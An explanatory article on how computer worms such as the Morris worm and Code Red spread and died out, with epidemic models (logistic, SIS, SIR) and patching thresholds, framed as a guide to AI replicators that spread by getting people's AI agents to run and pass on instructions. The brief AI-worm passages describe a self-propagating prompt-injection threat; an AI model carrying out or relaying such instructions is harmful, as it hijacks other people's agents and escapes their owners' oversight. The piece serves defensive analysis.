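# How computer worm outbreaks spread and ended, and what they suggest about AI replicators that depend on hosts

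## What a worm is and how its spread and decline are calculated

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, without anyone having to open a file or press a key. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to do this across much of the internet. Code Red (2001), SQL Slammer (2003), Conficker (2008) and WannaCry (2017) later reached far more machines, and in 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code. Outbreaks like these grow fast, run short of machines to infect, and then either die out or linger at a low level. The equations that describe them come from the mathematical study of infectious disease, which took its modern form in the 1920s.

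*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and passes a fully working copy of itself to other machines. It defines a virus as code that inserts itself into other programs and runs only when they run. Spafford traced the name "worm", short for "tapeworm", to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* and to researchers at Xerox PARC who built harmless worms that did useful work across a network. Because those early worms were benign, some people wanted to call the destructive program of 1988 a virus. Spafford preferred to go by the method of spreading, which is plain, because intent and damage are hard to judge. Eichin and Rochlis also preferred "virus", but their argument required treating the whole internet as the infected host. Spafford and worm modellers use "host" in its ordinary sense, to mean an individual machine. The term "host"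 can easily be extended to an online account or an AI agent on which a replicator runs.

A patch is a software change that removes the flaw a worm uses, which makes the host immune to attacks through that flaw. Filtering blocks the worm's traffic at a firewall or router but does not remove the worm from infected machines. Some worms are memory-resident, meaning they exist only in working memory and never on disk. A reboot removes such a worm but leaves the flaw, so the next probe can infect the machine again.

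A host-dependent AI replicator is an AI-driven process with no model weights of its own (the trained numbers that make a language model work). It spreads by getting other people's AI agents, programs in which a language model reads messages and acts on them, to carry out its instructions and pass them on. By Spafford's definitions it is closer to a virus, since it cannot run without the agent it has entered, but it spreads like a worm. Researchers have produced this kind of spread in experiments, but the record is short, while the record for worms covers nearly forty years. Worms also live on other people's machines, depend on a flaw that many hosts share, and lose hosts whenever an owner cleans, patches or retires a machine. Their history therefore includes measured cases of replicators that depend on other people's machines either running out of hosts or persisting. Nobody has yet been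 able to measure this at scale for AI.

### Growth by random probing

The simplest worm to model picks its targets at random. IPv4, the internet's older addressing scheme, has 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines, one random probe finds such a machine with probability N / 2^32. A host that sends r probes per second therefore finds, on average,

K = r × N / 2^32

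vulnerable machines per second. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, use this expression as the contact rate of a worm, and Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, derive it by looking at a very short interval of time. Two probes might hit the same machine within that interval, but the chance of this shrinks with the square of the interval, so it drops out of the calculation.

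K describes the opening of an outbreak, when almost every vulnerable machine is still free. Later, many probes land on machines that already carry the worm. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, only the fraction 1 − a of those hits produces a new infection. There are N·a infected hosts, each producing K·(1 − a) new ones per unit of time, and dividing by N gives

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a).

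*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) calls this the random constant spread model and fits it to Code Red. It is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-shaped curve, a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))), where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. The curve is almost exponential well before T, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, and flattens towards 100 percent well after T.

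Suppose a hypothetical worm sends 10 probes per second and 100,000 machines are vulnerable to it. Each probe has about one chance in 43,000 of finding a vulnerable machine. An infected host sends 36,000 probes an hour, so K is about 0.84 per hour and the doubling time is about 50 minutes. Starting from a single host, the worm takes 11 hours to infect the first 10,000 machines, nearly 14 hours to reach half of the 100,000, and less than three more hours to reach 90 percent.

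A worm spreads faster when more machines share the flaw, because K is proportional to N. If twice as many machines are vulnerable, the same program spreads twice as fast, so popular software gives a worm both more hosts and less time between infections. Staniford and colleagues remark that the speed depends on K alone and not on the number of machines, which is true for a fixed K, and they later note that K itself depends on N. They also tested the equation against a simulated worm that sent 10 probes per second, with 300,000 vulnerable machines. The equation's curve matched the simulation at K = 2.6 per hour, and the formula above gives 2.5.

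The equation describes an average outbreak, and two simulation studies disagree on how far a single outbreak can depart from it. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, it had infected 55 percent of vulnerable hosts on average, and no more than 80 percent in 95 of the runs. A few lucky probes in the first minutes shift the whole curve earlier. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, also ran 100 simulations, but found that the runs never differed by more than 0.227 percent of the population and concluded that worm spread is almost deterministic. Their runs probably varied less because each began with ten infected hosts and every copy at first took the same fixed time to reach its next server, which removes most of the early luck. Chance affects the early spread of a real worm, so an observed outbreak can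 run hours ahead of or behind the average while the curve keeps its shape.

### Removal, with and without immunity

The model so far assumes that machines never recover. In practice, owners reboot, clean and patch them, and the course of the outbreak depends heavily on whether those machines can be reinfected. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014) describe the two standard models in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a recovered host can be infected again, and the infection can persist at a steady level, called the endemic state. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a recovered host is permanently immune, and the infection always ends.

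Let μ be the removal rate, the share of infected hosts that stop being infectious per hour. If removals come at random, a host stays infectious for 1/μ hours on average. The SIS model subtracts these losses from the growth:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − μ·a.

The infected share, a, stops changing when 1 − a equals μ/K, so it settles at 1 − μ/K. The ratio K/μ is the reproduction number, R. It is the number of hosts that one infected host infects per hour early in the outbreak (K), multiplied by the number of hours it keeps infecting others (1/μ). If R is below 1, the worm declines from the start, and if R is above 1, it spreads until the uninfected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1/R.

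Now suppose the invented worm is memory-resident, every machine reboots once a day on average, and nobody patches anything. Then μ is 1/24, or about 0.042 per hour, and R is about 20. The infected share settles at about 95 percent. The reboots lengthen the initial doubling time from 50 minutes to 52. Uncoordinated reboots alone would end the outbreak only if the average machine restarted more often than every 72 minutes.

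Patching shrinks the vulnerable population, N, which lowers K and therefore R. R drops below 1 when fewer than about 5 percent of the original machines, roughly 5,000, remain unpatched. The table shows the same worm, with daily reboots, as patching proceeds.

| Machines still unpatched | K per hour | R | Infected share of the unpatched | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 20 | 95% | 95,000 |
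| 50,000 | 0.42 | 10 | 90% | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 2.0 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.050 | 1.2 | 17% | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.034 | 0.8 | 0% | 0 |

In every row but the last, about 5,000 unpatched machines are free of the worm at any moment. Patching one more machine therefore lowers the standing number of infected machines by one, down to the threshold, and there is no sign of collapse until patching is nearly complete. With 90 percent of the machines patched, 5,000 would still be infected.

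The 5 percent figure is based on the assumption that machines restart at random times. If each machine restarted at its own fixed hour every day, a newly infected one would on average be only 12 hours from its next restart. R would then be about 10, and the threshold about 10 percent. Restarting all the machines at the same instant would eliminate a purely memory-resident worm, but nobody is in a position to restart 100,000 machines that belong to different people.

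The SIR model applies when owners patch infected machines as they clean them. Zou, Gong and Towsley take the model from Kermack and McKendrick, who published it in 1927. Its main consequence, they state, is that the number of infectious hosts rises only while the number of susceptible hosts exceeds a critical value. That value is the removal rate divided by the infection rate per pair of hosts, and for the invented worm it is again about 5,000. If owners clean and patch each infected machine after a day on average, the number of infected machines peaks at around 80,000, nearly every vulnerable machine is infected once, and the last copy disappears 11 or 12 days after the peak. The worm is certain to die out, but only after it has used up its hosts, which is called burnout.

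If new vulnerable machines keep arriving, an infection can settle at a steady level instead of ending. *Analysis of some Epidemic Models in complex networks* (2021) gives the SIR equations for this case, with a constant inflow of susceptibles balanced by an equal outflow from every group. If owners replace each of the 100,000 machines every two years on average, and the new ones arrive unpatched, the steady level for the invented worm is about 130 infected machines. The worm would probably never reach that level, because the first wave leaves hardly any susceptible machines. New arrivals take about five weeks to bring the number back to 5,000, and by then the expected number of infected hosts is far below one. An inflow therefore sustains a worm only if some hosts stay infected through that gap, most likely machines that nobody looks after, or if somebody reintroduces the worm.

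Zou, Gong and Towsley consider the SIS model unsuitable for a single worm, because a machine that someone has cleaned or patched is likely to be immune afterwards. But they also report that a machine infected with Code Red became susceptible again when it rebooted. Both models can therefore apply to the same worm, with SIS describing machines whose owners only restart them and SIR describing machines whose owners patch them. The long-run result depends on how many machines are in each group.

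In the SIS model, even an endemic infection eventually dies out on any finite network, because a long enough run of chance recoveries will clear every host (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, *Virus Spread in Networks*, 2009). On a large network well above the threshold, this takes so long that it never happens in practice. Close to the threshold, it can matter. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a review that also covers epidemic models, describes persistence as increasingly fragile as R falls towards 1. Chance recoveries would be more likely to clear the 1,000 infected machines in the fourth row of the table than the 45,000 in the second.

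*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a statistical study of incidents in a large population of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses ever turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Those viruses spread when people exchanged software. Moore and colleagues argue that worms differ because they infect machines many orders of magnitude faster, while owners clean and patch at about the same pace as before. The threshold therefore has little bearing on whether a fast worm causes an outbreak. It matters later, when most machines have been patched and the worm's survival depends on the rest.

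### What the equations leave out

A worm's own traffic can slow its spread. In Zou, Gong and Towsley's two-factor model, the infection rate falls as more hosts are infected, because the worm's probes overload routers, and owners patch machines that the worm has not yet reached. Growth begins to slow when about half of the vulnerable machines are infected, compared with about 80 percent in the simple equation. They conclude that forecasts from the simple equation will always overestimate the spread. In their 2006 paper, they add that the main factor missing from the simple equation is human reaction for a slow worm and congestion for a fast one. SQL Slammer in 2003 is the standard example of congestion.

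The random-probing model also assumes that every machine can reach every other. Firewalls break this assumption, and so do worms that prefer addresses near their own. Zou and colleagues find that such local scanning speeds up a worm when the vulnerable machines are unevenly spread over the address space, which they usually are. Moore and colleagues think raising K is enough to account for this. A higher K may capture the worm's speed, but it doesn't show how the worm can persist behind firewalls. Staniford and colleagues note that a worm that gets through a firewall once can spread quickly among the machines inside, so an organisation may still have infected machines after weeks without contact with the outside outbreak. Instead of the model's single pool of machines, there are many small pools with rare crossings between them, and defenders have to clear each one.

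Some replicators travel along existing links, such as the entries in an email address book, instead of probing addresses. The average number of contacts can then mislead, because a few hosts may have a very large number of them. Networks with a few hubs and many sparsely connected members are called scale-free. *Opinion Dynamics* reports several results showing that these networks have no epidemic threshold, so an infection can persist however poorly it spreads. Van Mieghem and colleagues are more cautious. They put the threshold at one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records who is linked to whom. This threshold becomes very small in many kinds of large network, not only in scale-free ones. The 5 percent in the worked example therefore applies only to random probing. Where hubs do most of the spreading, patching 95 percent of the machines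 could fail to end the outbreak if the remaining 5 percent included the hubs, and patching the hubs first could end it much sooner.

### Worms too fast for people

In 2002 Staniford, Paxson and Weaver used the growth model to predict worms that would spread faster than people could respond. In the example above, the slow early phase takes 11 of the 14 hours. A worm released with a list of likely targets, compiled beforehand, would skip most of that phase. They simulated one with a list of 10,000 entries, 100 probes per second and a way for the copies to avoid scanning the same addresses, in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. It infected nearly all of them in roughly 15 minutes, and they called it a Warhol worm. They estimated that a "flash worm", released with a list of practically every vulnerable server, would take less than thirty seconds. At the time, people identified new worms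 mainly by writing to a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes SQL Slammer as the first real-world demonstration of the prediction.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 10 probes per second, to find how soon filtering would have to begin to keep the worm from infecting more than 1 percent of the hosts within a day. Filters that recognise the worm's content had to start within two hours. Filters that block the addresses of known infected machines had to start within 20 minutes, because every new infection adds an address to the list, whereas one description of the content covers all copies. Both figures assume filters throughout the network. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. In a more realistic simulation,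 with filters only at the 100 best-connected internet providers, a worm sending 100 probes per second still reached at least 18 percent of the hosts through the few paths the filters did not cover, however quickly filtering began.

The 2002 prediction by Staniford and colleagues also included a slower "contagion" worm, which sends no probes and spreads only when its hosts contact one another for other reasons, such as exchanging files. It would create almost no unusual traffic that could reveal it. To see how far such a worm might spread, they examined records of one university's connections to the KaZaA file-sharing network. In November 2001, about 5,800 machines at the university exchanged data with 9 million different outside addresses.

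## The Morris worm, 1988

In October 1988 the internet had about 60,000 hosts, most of them at universities, companies and government laboratories that did research. Gateways called mailbridges joined two of its networks, the Arpanet, which served researchers, and Milnet, which served military sites. On the evening of 2 November somebody started a worm that could run only on Sun 3 workstations and on VAX computers with a version of Unix derived from Berkeley's (BSD Unix). Three days later the *New York Times* named Robert T. Morris, a Cornell graduate student, as its author. Researchers have since named an AI worm after him.

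Cornell's mail logs show somebody testing one of the worm's routes from 19 October onwards. They also show the worm running at 17:01:59 on 2 November (all times here are US Eastern) and reaching a second Cornell machine at 17:04. But the outbreak may have started elsewhere. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that two people at Harvard traced it to a machine at MIT's AI laboratory. One of them said the worm's author had logged in to that machine remotely from Cornell. The machine was open to the public and its logging was broken, so nobody could establish whether the outbreak began there.

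### How it moved

The Morris worm found its targets in the infected machine's own files: the routing table, the list of machines whose users could log in without a password, and the addresses to which users forwarded their mail. It attacked gateways first. The worm also had routines for guessing addresses on nearby networks, but Eichin and Rochlis never saw it attack a guessed address when they ran it under observation, and they concluded that those routines probably did not work. Because the worm spread along existing links, the formula for random probing cannot be used to estimate its speed, and a machine that was not listed in other machines' files was fairly safe.

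The worm had four ways to get into a machine. One used a debug option in the mail program, sendmail, that was meant for testers. When the option was on, a sender could address a message to a series of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run them. Many suppliers shipped sendmail with this option available. Another used the finger service, which told outsiders who was using a machine. The service didn't check the length of the text it received, so an overlong line could overwrite part of the running program. The worm carried code for this attack only for VAX computers, and on a Sun the attempt just crashed the service.

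The third way was to guess passwords. Unix kept its encrypted passwords in a file that any user could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare them without leaving a trace in the security logs. It tried the account name and simple variations, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Spafford writes that some sites reported this quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Finally, the worm exploited trust between machines. Users could list other machines from which to log in without a password, and this trust was often mutual. People also reused passwords, so a password guessed on one machine could open accounts on others.

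Whichever route the worm took, a 99-line program arrived first, as source code. The target machine had to compile this program, which then fetched the rest of the worm. Once running, the worm read its files into memory and deleted them from disk, so it remained only in memory. It contained no code to halt its spread.

### The fault that exposed it

The worm had a mechanism apparently meant to limit the number of copies on each machine. A new copy looked for an older one, the two exchanged random numbers, and the loser was supposed to shut down. One copy in seven skipped this check and could never lose. Spafford suggests the exception may have been a defence against administrators who might plant a fake copy to switch off the real ones. He thinks it was the main reason machines filled up with copies.

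Copies also accumulated for other reasons. If several arrived within a few seconds of each other, only one could answer later arrivals, and the rest became immune to the check. On a slow machine the exchange timed out and the new copy kept running, which added to the load. Seeley calculated in *A Tour of the Worm* that even a copy that lost the exchange would survive at least 15 minutes and attack at least eight more hosts before it stopped. New copies also did not inherit their parent's list of infected machines, so they soon attacked the machine they had come from.

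Seeley worked at the University of Utah, where the worm infected the main computer science machine at 23:49. The machine's load average, roughly the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 after half an hour and 16 after 72 minutes, and at 01:06 the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, who looked after the machine, killed the worms at 01:20. By 01:41 new infections had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the machine down. At 02:21 it was running again with a load of 37, although he was still killing copies.

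This is an extreme case of removal without immunity, the SIS case. Forys cleared the machine within about 90 minutes of the first infection, a very high removal rate, but infected neighbours put the worm back within minutes. At the University of Chicago, one machine logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell to infect it through the finger service in seven and a half hours. If that many attempts succeeded on a single machine, about 32 of the copies would be the kind that never shut down.

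Eichin and Rochlis call the faulty check critical to the worm's ultimate "failure", because the load made people notice the worm and fight it. Berkeley's staff did find it because of an unusual load on their gateway, but there were other signs. Staff at SRI, a research institute in California, noticed odd commands and swollen audit logs, and the worm left error messages on many machines by opening and dropping connections. A worm that kept to one copy per machine would probably have spread unseen for longer, but not indefinitely. It might also have spread more slowly, since a machine with many copies attacked many targets at once. Seeley leaves open whether the check was weak by mistake or as a deliberate compromise between speed and concealment.

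### Two days of response

By shortly before midnight on 2 November, Berkeley's researchers had worked out that the worm spread through mail and through trust between machines, and they began to shut services down. At 02:28 Peter Yee of NASA, who was working with them, sent the first warning to a mailing list of network administrators. A little before 06:00, 13 hours after the worm's release, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted an interim fix. It switched off sendmail's debug option and advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, the program that assembles compiled code. Renaming was the more useful step because the worm could not build itself without those tools, whatever route it took into a machine.

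Sites that applied only the mail patch were reinfected. Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory in California, patched one VAX, reconnected it as a test and saw it catch the worm again. Staff at Purdue, including Spafford, found that the patch was not enough at 14:50 on Thursday, 3 November, and Spafford warned others. He writes that people at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than 12 hours and had never said so publicly. His claim is hard to reconcile with the account by Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT. They write that their group found out at about 18:00, when a colleague saw an attack coming from a machine they had thought immune.

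The finger route stayed open longest, mainly because messages about it did not get through in time. Edward Wang of Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 08:00 on Thursday, but the colleague he wrote to did not read the message for 12 hours. Two people at Purdue independently worked it out at 18:00, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the university. Bostic posted a patch at 22:18, about 14 hours after Wang's message. (Spafford gives 19:19, apparently a Pacific time that he did not convert.) The patches arrived corrupted, and many sites had no usable copy until Friday.

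Staff at Purdue had meanwhile found a simpler defense. The worm always tried to build its program under the same name in the same temporary directory. If an administrator first created a directory with that name, the worm could not write its file, and the infection failed. Purdue's staff tested this repeatedly, and Spafford published it at 21:20 on Thursday. Administrators could use it without source code or expert help, though an attacked machine still wasted time compiling the worm.

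The Defense Communications Agency closed the mailbridges between the Arpanet and Milnet at 11:30 on Thursday and kept them closed until 11:00 on Friday. But the worm had already reached the military side, entering a machine at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at 23:45 on Wednesday, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The agency's monitoring centre had not recognised the outbreak in its own data because the worm's traffic looked routine, and it learned of the attack from a university.

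MIT's team finished reconstructing the worm's source code at 05:00 on Friday, and Berkeley's team finished at 09:00. Bostic posted the final patches at 17:20, two days and a few minutes after release. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had tracked the worm from Harvard, considered it "pretty much eliminated" by 18:00.

### The cost of cutting the connection

When administrators heard that the worm travelled by mail, many of them turned mail off. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still get in through the finger service and guessed passwords, but news of the fix could no longer arrive, so the worm could keep running on those machines. Sites that relied on them to relay mail also lost contact.

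The best-documented harm from shutting down machines to fight the worm was the delay of a warning from Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom the worm's author had telephoned. At 03:34 on Thursday, Sudduth anonymously posted three measures that would stop the worm, including one against the finger attack, which nobody else had yet understood. The message reached the relay machine relay.cs.net 13 minutes later and stayed there because the operators had shut the machine down. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours, but the time stamps they reprint show more than 46 hours at the relay and about 50 hours from Harvard to MIT, which agrees with Seeley's "almost two days". When the message arrived at MIT on Saturday morning, the final patches had been out for half a day.

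Eichin and Rochlis rate cutting every connection, rather than just turning off mail, as simple to do and very effective in stopping the worm at the site that did it. But it hurt everyone who relied on that site to relay mail or share its findings, and the site itself if it had no other source of news. Livermore disconnected early on Thursday but stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone, and it had fixes on all its computers that day. Los Alamos, another government laboratory, had no Unix expert and got contradictory advice secondhand. It received its first patch on Thursday evening.

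Berkeley and MIT never cut their outside links, and their teams did most of the analysis of the worm. Eichin and Rochlis credit the open connection for this. Both sites also had Unix source code and people who knew it well, so comparing them with disconnected sites doesn't isolate the effect of staying connected. Still, there are records of patches and warnings reaching disconnected sites late. Some sites stayed off the network for more than three weeks.

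### How many machines it infected

The usual figure of 6,000 infected hosts came from a television interview. On Thursday evening two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 hosts at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis describe the 10 percent as "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some of them turned the result into "at least 6,000".

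Infection rates varied far too much between sites for such a step. The following comes from the National Computer Security Center, Spafford, and Eichin and Rochlis.

| Site | What people there reported |
|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | 210 attempts in 12 hours, no susceptible machine |
| Army Ballistic Research Laboratory | One or two hosts attacked |
| MIT | About 10% of 2,000 hosts (the guess) |
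| SRI, one research centre | A third to a half of over 120 machines infected |
| Stanford | "Most" of the campus Unix machines, about 2,500 |

The Pennsylvania and SRI entries are the most useful because they show how much depended on which systems a site ran and how its staff had set them up. At Pennsylvania, the worm tried to break in every three or four minutes but could not succeed. At SRI, 40 to 60 machines or more went down in one centre, but a neighbouring SRI laboratory was almost untouched because its machines kept few lists of other hosts. MIT's main servers, whose administrators had already switched off the debug option, also escaped.

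Stoll estimated that the worm had infected about 1,000 hosts across the whole network by 04:00 on Thursday, when overloaded links were already slowing it. Growth from one machine to 1,000 in 11 hours means an average doubling time of a little over an hour. Stoll also reported "more than 15" infected Arpanet hosts at 01:00, which would imply a doubling time of only half an hour between then and 04:00. But 15 is surely too low a starting point, because Spafford's chronology has the worm at 16 separate sites by 01:00, and several of them must have had more than one infected machine. A doubling time of about an hour is the safer figure, though it still depends on one person's estimate, made during the outbreak.

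Later totals are just as uncertain. Spafford first wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of machines, which means fewer than 3,000. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford gave 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10 percent, and attributed the range to "some estimates". Seeley put the total at "hundreds or thousands". If the report from Stanford is right, that campus alone had more than 1,250 infected machines, so a final total of 1,000 would be much too low. A number in the low thousands fits most of the evidence, and 6,000 is best taken as an upper guess. None of these accounts gives the number of Sun 3s and BSD VAXes online, so the share of susceptible machines that the worm reached is unknown.

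### The last copies, and CERT

Copies of the worm were still running after Stoll's verdict. At 23:00 on Thursday the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had connected a protected machine to Milnet as a trap. It caught a live copy at 00:30 on Saturday, more than 25 hours later. Two nights earlier Pennsylvania had been logging an infection attempt every few minutes, so the long wait suggests that few copies were left. But the trap was also a new machine, so it would have been missing from the lists the worm used to find targets. Most sites were back on the network by 8 November. Monitoring equipment kept recording attempts from surviving copies until early December, and Spafford reports none after that.

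The worm therefore lasted about a month, but for nearly all of that time only a few copies were left. Each copy survived only until someone rebooted its machine, and it could spread only to unpatched machines. The accounts do not identify the last infected machines, whose owners may not have known that anything was wrong.

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center gathered researchers and officials to review the outbreak. They concluded that the worm had ended so quickly almost entirely because Unix experts knew one another and had started telephoning. They recommended a permanent coordination centre, though nobody set one up at that point. They also recommended a response team that could assemble at short notice and a bank of telephone lines for announcements, since the patches had travelled over the same network as the worm.

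In a second incident, on 29 November, an intruder broke into a Milnet machine through an old flaw in a file-transfer program, and the operators again cut the links between Milnet and the Arpanet. Two days of rumour followed, partly because the Defense Communications Agency tried to pass the disconnection off as a test. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It was to be a switchboard for security emergencies, with volunteers from laboratories and federal agencies as technical advisers. Its charter covered only the Arpanet and Milnet. Spafford pointed out that the internet's other networks might have nobody to call, and that separate teams for each could become rivals.

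## Code Red, 2001

Code Red infected machines that ran Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server. A search component of IIS did not check the length of requests. The Morris worm had used the same kind of flaw in the finger service. The security company eEye disclosed the IIS flaw on 18 June 2001. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default. Microsoft (2001) warned in bulletin MS01-033 that a web server was open to attack even if its search service was not running.

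Owners probably had more time to patch their machines than the main study of the outbreak suggests. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, date Microsoft's patch to 26 June, as does the version published in 2002 by Moore, Shannon and claffy. But Microsoft first posted the bulletin on 18 June, and its revision history mentions no patch added in the following weeks. The email announcing it, which Ryan Finley (2001) forwarded to a mailing list as *FW: Microsoft Security Bulletin MS01-033*, is also dated 18 June. The patch therefore probably came out 24 days before the first version of the worm and 31 days before the second. However, Microsoft did not release a patch that worked on all versions of Windows 2000, including the original release without later updates, until 21 August.

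### The same list for every copy, then a different one

Version 1 appeared on 12 July. Each copy ran about a hundred threads, or parallel strands of the program, and each thread picked its targets with a random number generator. Such a generator produces a series of numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. In version 1 the seed depended only on the thread's number, so every copy worked through the same hundred lists of addresses in the same order. A new copy spent its time probing addresses that older copies had already infected or failed to infect. Only the copies furthest down the lists reached new machines, so the number of infections grew linearly instead of exponentially.

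Researchers at CAIDA, the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis in San Diego, observed this from outside by monitoring a large block of addresses at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Infected machines kept probing the same 23 addresses in the block. When Moore and colleagues rebuilt the worm's generator, it produced the same 23. The first three machines to probe the block were not on any of the lists, so the worm's author had probably broken into them separately to start the outbreak. They appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China.

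Version 2 began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Each copy used a different seed, so each searched a different series of addresses. CAIDA describes the two versions as identical apart from the seed, but Staniford and colleagues write that version 2 also stopped defacing websites and added an attack on the White House's site. Neither change would have affected how fast the worm spread.

### How CAIDA counted the infected machines

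The UCSD block covered one in every 256 IPv4 addresses and contained no vulnerable machines. CAIDA also had data from two smaller blocks at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The researchers counted a machine as infected if it tried to open web connections to at least two unused addresses in these blocks. They found 359,104 infected machines, counted by IP address, between 10:00 and midnight. At the peak, more than 2,000 new ones appeared each minute. An infected machine sent about 11 probes per second.

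The data are weakest around the peak. At 16:30 UTC a router on the UCSD campus began to block traffic to the monitored addresses, because the worm was congesting the network. From then on the researchers had only the Berkeley data and sampled records from that router. A gap between 16:51 and 17:21 left a false spike of 7,700 machines in one minute. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) believe the true infection rate declined smoothly from 16:30 to 18:00, but nobody knows how long it stayed above 2,000 a minute.

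The total may miss some infected machines, because several machines behind a shared internet connection can appear as a single address. The researchers also saw 390 addresses from a range reserved for private networks, which suggests the worm had got into internal networks that CAIDA could not observe.

### How fast it doubled

*Inside the Slammer Worm* gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. But CAIDA fitted a growth rate K of 1.6 per hour to its own data, which implies a doubling time of ln 2 / 1.6 hours, or 26 minutes. The 37-minute figure is very close to 1/K, the time in which an outbreak grows by a factor of about 2.7, so somebody may have mistaken 1/K for the doubling time.

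A second fit supports the shorter figure. Stuart Staniford posted his model in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread* (2001) less than eight hours after the worm stopped spreading, and called it "late night, hasty math". He and his colleagues fitted it to the hourly number of probes received by the Chemical Abstracts Service and found a K of 1.8, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes.

The raw probe rate gives a very different answer. If each of 360,000 machines sends 11 probes a second to random addresses, the standard formula for random probing gives a K of 3.3 and a doubling time of 12.5 minutes. All four figures can be compared by the peak each implies, because in the simple growth model new infections per hour peak at K × N / 4, where N is the number of vulnerable machines. Every figure in this table is calculated with N set at 360,000, except the published 37 minutes and the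 two fitted values of K.

| Basis | K per hour | Doubling time | New infections per minute at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doubling time | 1.1 | 37 minutes | 1,700 |
| CAIDA's fit | 1.6 | 26 minutes | 2,400 |
| Staniford's fit | 1.8 | 23 minutes | 2,700 |
| 11 probes per second | 3.3 | 12.5 minutes | 5,000 |

CAIDA's measured peak of just over 2,000 new infections a minute is too high for the first row and far too low for the last. The timing also counts against the last row. At a K of 3.3, an outbreak that began with one infected machine at 10:00 would have reached half of all vulnerable machines before 14:00, but CAIDA's fitted curve reaches that point at 16:00. The best estimate is a doubling time of about 25 minutes.

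A K of 1.6 would have required each infected machine to try only about 5.3 new addresses a second, roughly half the 11 probes a second that CAIDA saw. Repeated requests may explain the difference, because a computer normally resends a connection request that gets no reply, and most addresses the worm tried would not have replied. Moore and colleagues do not say whether their count includes such repeats. If it does, an average of two requests per address would be enough to account for the difference.

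Another possible reason is that many infected machines were home or office computers, so fewer than 359,000 may have been on at any one moment. Each new infection also took time, because the worm had to open a connection and send about 4 kilobytes before the new copy could start. Congestion and countermeasures, which Zou and colleagues add to the simple model, probably matter less here because they mostly slow the later part of an outbreak. Delay in noticing infected machines can be ruled out because a machine sending 11 probes a second would hit CAIDA's large block about every 23 seconds.

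### Stopped by the calendar

Code Red checked the date on the infected machine's clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, sent a flood of traffic to the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant. Version 2 had started only 14 hours before the spreading phase ended. Nearly all copies stopped looking for new machines at midnight UTC, as 19 July ended.

The cutoff probably prevented few infections. Staniford and colleagues found that the number of copies had stopped growing a few hours earlier. Moore and colleagues think the worm would still have found more machines, but at a falling rate. On their fitted curve, it had infected 99 percent of the vulnerable machines before 19:00. The cutoff did prevent weeks of continuous probing and reinfection.

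The attack on the White House website failed because the worm's author had coded in the site's numeric address instead of its name. The site's webmaster changed the address, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001). The worm also checked that a web server was answering at the old address before it attacked, so most of the flood of traffic was never sent.

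Code Red stayed only in memory, so a reboot removed it, but the machine could soon be infected again. When nearly all vulnerable machines are infected, each vulnerable address receives about K successful probes an hour. If K is 1.6, a rebooted machine would be reinfected after 37 minutes on average. CAIDA reports that the worm reinfected many machines while their owners were applying the patch. It also infected windowsupdate.microsoft.com, Microsoft's site for distributing updates.

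Staniford and colleagues attribute the worm's survival to machines with wrong clocks. A machine whose clock was still set to a date between the 1st and the 19th would have kept probing after 20 July, and only a few such machines were needed to restart the outbreak. On 30 July, kc claffy of CAIDA warned network operators in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* (2001) that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within hours of midnight UTC on 1 August. She added that if an operator blocked web traffic to a vulnerable customer, that customer could not download the patch.

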